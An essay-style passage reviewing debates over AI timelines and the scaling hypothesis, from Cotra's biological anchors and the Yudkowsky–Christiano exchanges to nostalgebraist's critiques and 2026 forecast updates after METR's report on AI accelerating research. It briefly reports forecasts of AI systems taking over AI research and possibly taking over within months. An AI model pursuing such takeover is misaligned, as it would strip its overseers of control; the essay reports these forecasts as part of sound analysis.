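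Finnveden estimated that near-perfect test scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of about $1 billion. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times would be enough. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, but he expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce the cost to perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion within five to ten years. Such a model could automate much customer service and routine office work, though probably not most of the economy. The weak point is inferring job performance from test scores, since, as Finnveden acknowledged, models often solve a test by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

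Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had meanwhile circulated a draft report estimating when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her method resembles Moravec's but explicitly estimates the computation needed for training. As Finnveden summarises it, she began with the brain's operations per second, added a factor of ten because artificial networks are probably less efficient, and converted the result into a parameter count. She then used scaling laws to estimate how many training samples a network of that size would need.

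The compute needed for each sample depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, or how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. For GPT-3 this is one token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. Learning how to learn a new skill might have a horizon 100,000 times as long, which would multiply the training compute by the same factor. Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute, assuming that hardware prices would fall tenfold every eight or nine years.

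Cotra's 80% range for the size of a transformative model ran from 3 × 10^11 parameters, less than twice GPT-3's count, to 10^18, nearly six million times GPT-3's. Finnveden's curves approached perfect scores near the middle of that range, which he counted as some evidence for her median. In August 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to be transformative.

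### Yudkowsky and Christiano on GPT-3

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of long written conversations between Yudkowsky and several people who disagreed with him. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought that GPT-3 was already essentially the technology needed for AGI, and that people only had to scale it up steadily over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that the discovery would probably come as a surprise.

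Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked Yudkowsky how strongly GPT-3 supported Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called it "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", because Dario Amodei had made something like a prediction in advance. This did not convince him that the same design with 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times GPT-3's size, would match a person. He also rejected estimates based on the brain, such as Cotra's, because they compare two systems whose workings nobody understands.

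Yudkowsky went slightly further in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman in which Cotra also took part. He called GPT-3 "noticeable evidence" for Amodei and Christiano, whose theories had predicted its success more narrowly than his own. But he warned against giving them too much credit. Somebody who always bets that a trend will continue wins a little each time and loses a great deal when it stops, so a disappointing GPT-4 would count against the theory more than GPT-3 had counted for it. Shulman replied that scaling laws had held while compute grew by a factor of 10^8 or 10^9, which made him confident that they would hold for another factor of 100, but not for another 10^10.

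Yudkowsky also described what GPT-4 might look like on Christiano's view. If GPT-3 had cost $12 million, somebody should be willing to spend $120 million on its successor two years later. Better algorithms would add roughly another factor of three, making the total improvement about 30 times. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if such a model scored as the graphs predicted but seemed little smarter in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep improving along with the scores, and with GPT-4 they did. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 specifically to converse, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

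The deeper disagreement was over whether GPT-3 lacked something essential. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky talked in September 2021, Christiano said he saw no missing "core of generality" and expected models to "gracefully glide up" to human level. He thought more layers, and perhaps a different training objective, would be enough. Yudkowsky agreed that later models would stop seeming confused, but expected this to take a big architectural innovation, "not Stack More Layers".

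Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into a bet and failed. Christiano listed possible changes to the Transformer and asked which ones would count as big. Yudkowsky counted several, and Christiano observed that by this standard the field was already making more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky answered that big changes often bring only small improvements, and that he could not say beforehand which would matter. He also declined to describe the innovations he had in mind because he did not want to help anyone build them, and this made his position very hard to test.

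The conversation also weakened Yudkowsky's old argument from evolution. Christiano thought that the difference between chimpanzees and people was mostly brain size. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have much larger brains than people and dinosaurs had much larger bodies, so if size were enough, intelligence should have appeared much earlier. But when Cotra pressed him, he said his view did not strictly require a major algorithmic innovation between chimpanzees and people. He was surer that primates had started with algorithms that scaled better than those of dinosaurs. Cotra later asked why AI could not already have had its corresponding innovation, for example with the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. This was a strong objection because the scaling hypothesis describes an early breakthrough followed by a long period of growth.

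### How far opinion moved

Alignment researchers disagreed about which kind of AI to study. Christiano had argued in 2016 that they should prepare for scaled-up versions of familiar systems. In the comments on his own post, Jones complained that a lot of safety work would help only with "a hypothetical kind of AI". Others defended that work, arguing that a researcher might reasonably focus on the possibility that AGI was still far away, or might lose too much productivity by changing fields. There were also few well-defined projects on language models that newcomers could join. One commenter imagined a safety group in 2010 that had worked only on the AI designs of that year. It might have attracted money and talent with early results, or become a laughing stock by 2015, when deep learning replaced those designs.

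These comments show that people were reconsidering their priorities, but not how many changed what they worked on. The evidence on timelines is also thin and mostly testimony. In a later comment under the same post, a reader reported that engineers at companies training large models often expected AGI within five to ten years, and complained that LessWrong discussed this view too little. In his 2022 review, Gwern still described scaling as a minority position among deep-learning researchers.

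Surveys cover the wider field better than they cover LessWrong. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Most researchers therefore seem to have changed their minds after ChatGPT, two or three years later than Jones.

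### From compute to the speed of research

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and long-time LessWrong writer. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Like Cotra's, its forecasting model still estimates how much "effective compute" a milestone requires, counting better algorithms as extra hardware. The group first set that requirement using the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other measures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: the revenue of AI companies and, their favourite, how much AI speeds up those companies' own programmers.

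Forecast dates were already getting earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. A larger change followed on 5 November, when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on 11 weeks of research at Anthropic, the laboratory Amodei now leads.

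METR examined internal data, interviewed employees and tracked a score that combines many tests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the score had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR's central estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how hard the tests were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

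Several well-known forecasters changed their views within days. Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (November 2026) that Christiano now thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause in development. Five years earlier, Christiano had described a gradual process that would take decades. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

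The AI Futures Project responded on 10 November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they had not expected AI to accelerate research this much so soon. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. That put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

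The calculation depends heavily on METR's two estimates. With the lowest alternative figure for the acceleration, 1.1, AI's contribution would fall to about 8%. METR stressed that the 80% share is a guess. It also concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. If that conclusion is right, the main reason for the group's new forecast is closer to the self-improvement Yudkowsky described in 2013 than to the loss curve that persuaded Gwern in 2020.

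## The dissenters and the evidence since

GPT-3 disappointed some well-informed readers. Within days of the paper's release, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous writer who worked in machine learning, wrote *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, which also appeared on LessWrong. He liked language models and ran a GPT-2 bot on the blogging site Tumblr. Two years later, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* described the view in that post's title as the consensus of the time.

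### Whether lower loss matters soon enough

Nostalgebraist saw GPT-3 as just a larger GPT-2. GPT-2 had taught people something new about large Transformers, but by 2020 everyone knew it. He was unimpressed by few-shot learning. On SuperGLUE, a set of hard language tests, one example in the prompt helped, but further examples added little. For arithmetic, OpenAI had put 50 solved problems in the prompt. Anyone who can add needs far fewer to recognise an addition problem, so he could not see what the fiftieth example taught the model. He suggested testing the model on an invented arithmetic in which familiar symbols had new meanings. A model that could reason in general should learn it almost as easily as real arithmetic.

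Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that larger models would become more capable, and that GPT-3 had confirmed it. nostalgebraist agreed but thought the prediction was already familiar. The confirmation mattered to other readers. One commenter went from 60% to 90% confident that language models could keep scaling, and raised their estimate of the chance of transformative AI within five years from 20% to 30%.

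nostalgebraist argued at greater length with a user called dxu about how to read the graphs in the GPT-3 paper's appendix. nostalgebraist pointed out that few-shot scores had mostly levelled off by 175 billion parameters on many tasks, including at least five of the six reading-comprehension tests, while still trailing models with task-specific training. dxu answered that a flat curve might only mean that the model was still too small, and listed eight tasks on which scores had been flat or noisy and then risen sharply. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score barely changed between 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters and then jumped. nostalgebraist rechecked the graphs and decided that most of these jumps looked like noise. The graphs covered only eight models, too few to settle the matter. Another commenter noted that somebody had closed half the gap on one of the flat tasks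 just by rewriting the prompt.

In a second post, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist reduced the enthusiasts' case to four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more compute and data, and no new ideas, so somebody will.
2. The loss may go on falling until only the true unpredictability of text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities.
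4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably more intelligent.

He accepted the first three but doubted the fourth, because the important abilities might emerge only with the last small reduction in loss, which no realistic budget would reach. Gwern had the same worry until GPT-3 changed his mind, so the dispute was over whether GPT-3 was much more intelligent than GPT-2.

Much of nostalgebraist's evidence came from BERT-Large, an earlier Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. With ordinary training on each task, it did about as well on most of OpenAI's tests as GPT-3 did with examples in its prompt. Either prompting failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or a 500-fold increase in size had improved it very little. He thought prompting could never show which, because a language model continues a text, and the likeliest continuation may not be the best answer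 it could give. He preferred tests that train the model on the task, which rewards right answers much as food at the end of a maze rewards a rat.

When he published the draft four months after writing it, he added a correction noting that P-tuning, which uses training to find a good prompt, had already made GPT-style models competitive with BERT models of similar size. This favours the first explanation, that ordinary prompts fail to bring out a model's full ability, although he knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

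Other experiments supported the same conclusion. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) found that a well-written prompt with no examples could beat a few-shot prompt, and suggested that examples mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned. The pseudonymous writer janus extended this work and found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation.

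In a comment on the draft, janus reported testing GPT-3 on sorting five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% when the prompt imitated Python code and its documentation, even though the code contained no extra information about how to sort. janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but could not always use that skill. nostalgebraist suspected that the model was blending compressed memories of programming tutorials that included short sorted lists. The effect also varies by model. When somebody later tried lists of ten numbers on a newer OpenAI model, plain English and code both gave about 60%, and 32 examples lowered the score to about 25%.

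nostalgebraist and janus also disagreed about whether abilities arrive suddenly. nostalgebraist argued that training works against sudden jumps. The loss penalises very bad predictions most heavily, so a growing model improves first at whatever it does worst and becomes passable at almost everything while still small. Scale then makes its failures rarer. janus replied that many tasks need a long run of correct steps. If a task takes 100 tokens and the model gets each one acceptably right 90% of the time, it will almost never succeed. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. nostalgebraist had not considered this argument and thought it might explain the sudden improvement in arithmetic. But he pointed out that writing ordinary prose also takes many steps and had improved smoothly.

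In a LessWrong discussion in November 2021, Gwern made a broader version of the point, arguing that the loss curve is smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which may improve in a burst. A critic found it suspicious that abrupt improvements always seemed to occur in abilities that were hard to measure, while the measurable ones improved smoothly. The critic added that ratings of a Google chatbot had risen almost in a straight line as its predictions improved. Gwern's argument also weakens his own side's case, because if the loss does not show which abilities come next, it gives little support to a forecast that the next tenfold increase will matter.

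Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, supported both of them. In another correction to his draft, nostalgebraist noted that the BIG-Bench organisers had shown two tasks that improved smoothly and two that jumped at around 100 billion parameters. When he reviewed his 2020 post in late 2021, he withdrew his description of the GPT-3 paper as about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable. He also admitted that OpenAI's decision to sell access to the model had "blindsided" him, because he had never imagined anyone would use few-shot prompts in practice. He stood by his criticism of the idea that GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt.

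His boldest forecast has fared worse. The 2021 draft expected little from the abstract reasoning of larger language models. It predicted that they would be useful but "banal", and would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. A commenter on the 2020 post had never managed to get GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!", by the researcher Sophie Huiberts, called them the field's two big open problems. The same month brought an AI proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI.

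These results don't show that pretraining alone would have been enough, because developers had by then added other kinds of training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as a major new stage. The model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever worked. Models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back when an approach fails.

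That resembles something nostalgebraist thought was missing. In his reply to janus, he described his own reasoning as a game between a "babbler", which produces plausible arguments much as GPT does, and a "critic", which throws most of them out. A language model that has started a bad argument can only continue it, so he expected reasoning to work better with a language model inside a larger system. He was right that prediction needed something added to it. He also doubted that Transformers would readily develop the critic internally, but reinforcement learning trained much of the critic's behaviour into the same network.

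Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of training, because a computer can check a proof. *A Bear Case* (2025), a later sceptical forecast on LessWrong, predicted that the training would not generalise much to areas where answers are hard to verify. It also predicted that longer chains of reasoning would not solve mathematics, which looks much less safe after November 2026. In *when will LLMs become human-level bloggers?* (2025), nostalgebraist granted that the models had "seriously impressive math and coding chops" but found it very strange that they still rarely wrote anything worth reading for its own sake. By then he no longer described them as larger versions of GPT-2, but complained that their abilities were so uneven.

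### Whether compute or ideas drive progress

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the practice of predicting AI from the brain's computing power, and his objection did not depend on how intelligent GPT-3 was. He presented it in a series of imaginary dialogues that begins with Moravec in 1988 and ends with Cotra's report. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky thought counting operations was no better, because a machine that works differently from a brain may need vastly more or fewer of them.

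Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late. Her report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a better method long before anyone could afford the one her report assumed.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the report, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report did not make. He said the report did not require AI to arrive through present-day methods. Its estimates were closer to a loose upper limit, so somebody with other reasons to expect AI sooner could still accept them. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it makes the median date of 2052, the number most readers remembered, much less informative.

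Alexander returned to the dispute in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which compared Cotra's assumptions with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. She had been close on spending and on the price of computing. But she expected better algorithms to make each unit of compute about 1.3 times as effective every year, and the real figure was about three. Since compute itself grew 3.6 times a year, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, while her model implied growth of 3.6 times. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230. With Epoch's numbers, an updated version of her model predicts AGI in 2030.

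Cotra had taken her figure mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, then lowered it. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. nostalgebraist had noticed the weakness but mentioned it only in passing, as his main complaint was that her model relied on Moore's Law. Gwern had used the same study to arrive at 2038 as the date for a model that predicts text as well as a person. At Epoch's rate, the cost reduction he was waiting for would take about nine years instead of nearly nineteen, moving his date to 2029.

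Alexander thought Cotra had been right about most things, because progress had been smooth and measurable and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. A LessWrong reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), argued that Yudkowsky had won the debate. It cited test-time compute as the kind of change he had meant. Letting a model work through a problem at length before answering meant developers could improve results without training a much larger one. The reply conceded that this felt like a smaller change than the invention of the Transformer, and a commenter objected that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Yudkowsky was closer on timing, but he expected AI early because he thought researchers would find a different paradigm, and so far they have mostly improved the one they had.

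Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might resemble the brain, argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models will not scale to superintelligence but that a more brain-like kind of AI will. People invented language, science and industry without anyone to copy, which suggests to him that the brain has a fairly simple and powerful learning method that AI researchers have yet to discover. Once somebody gets it working, he thinks it could go from unimpressive to superintelligent on modest hardware with perhaps 30 person-years of further work or less. This is close to the original insight-centred view. The record of language models can make that view seem less necessary but cannot refute it, because it concerns a system that nobody has built. Byrnes also has to explain how language models can solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades without the learning method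 he considers essential.

Even within the current paradigm, better methods now seem to matter at least as much as larger budgets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put many tests on a common scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that is right and compute grows 3.6-fold a year, algorithms account for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, as Epoch estimates, their share is a little under half.

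Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cast doubt on whether gains from algorithms can be neatly separated from gains from compute. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much efficiency each had added, and combined the results with estimates from other research. They could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest appeared only at larger scales, because the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM networks grows with compute. The same invention may therefore save a large laboratory much more compute than a small one.

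This finding partly supports both views. The Transformer was an idea, and extra compute would have achieved much less without it. The result is also further evidence that Gwern overrated recurrent networks. But the strong scaling hypothesis always depended on researchers having already found a scalable architecture, and a scalable architecture is more or less one whose advantage increases with size, as the Transformer's does.

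On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models used less than about 320 times GPT-3's compute, whereas Gwern had estimated that human-level prediction would take 2.2 million times as much.

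GPT-3's scaling formula predicts that a model trained with 320 times as much compute as GPT-3 would have a loss of about 1.31 nats, 24% below GPT-3's. The drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was about 25%, so scaling up the 2020 methods should have produced roughly one more improvement of that size. Claude models now do work that takes skilled people a day or more, which is a much larger change than most people saw between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Parameter counts did not follow the old trend either. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

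Anyone who had extrapolated the 2020 recipe with its algorithms held fixed would therefore have expected today's abilities to require far more compute and arrive much later. The strong hypothesis is only that progress can continue without further major inventions, so it is compatible with methods that train a scalable network with less compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work.

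Reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with the strong hypothesis. If it counts as a major invention, and frontier models could not have reached their present abilities without it, the hypothesis is false as Gwern stated it. A defender can reply that learning by trial and error is decades old and became this useful only when laboratories applied it to large pretrained networks. The direct test would be to pretrain a model with roughly Gwern's figure of 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, about 7 × 10^29 operations, and do no further training, but nobody has come close to doing that.
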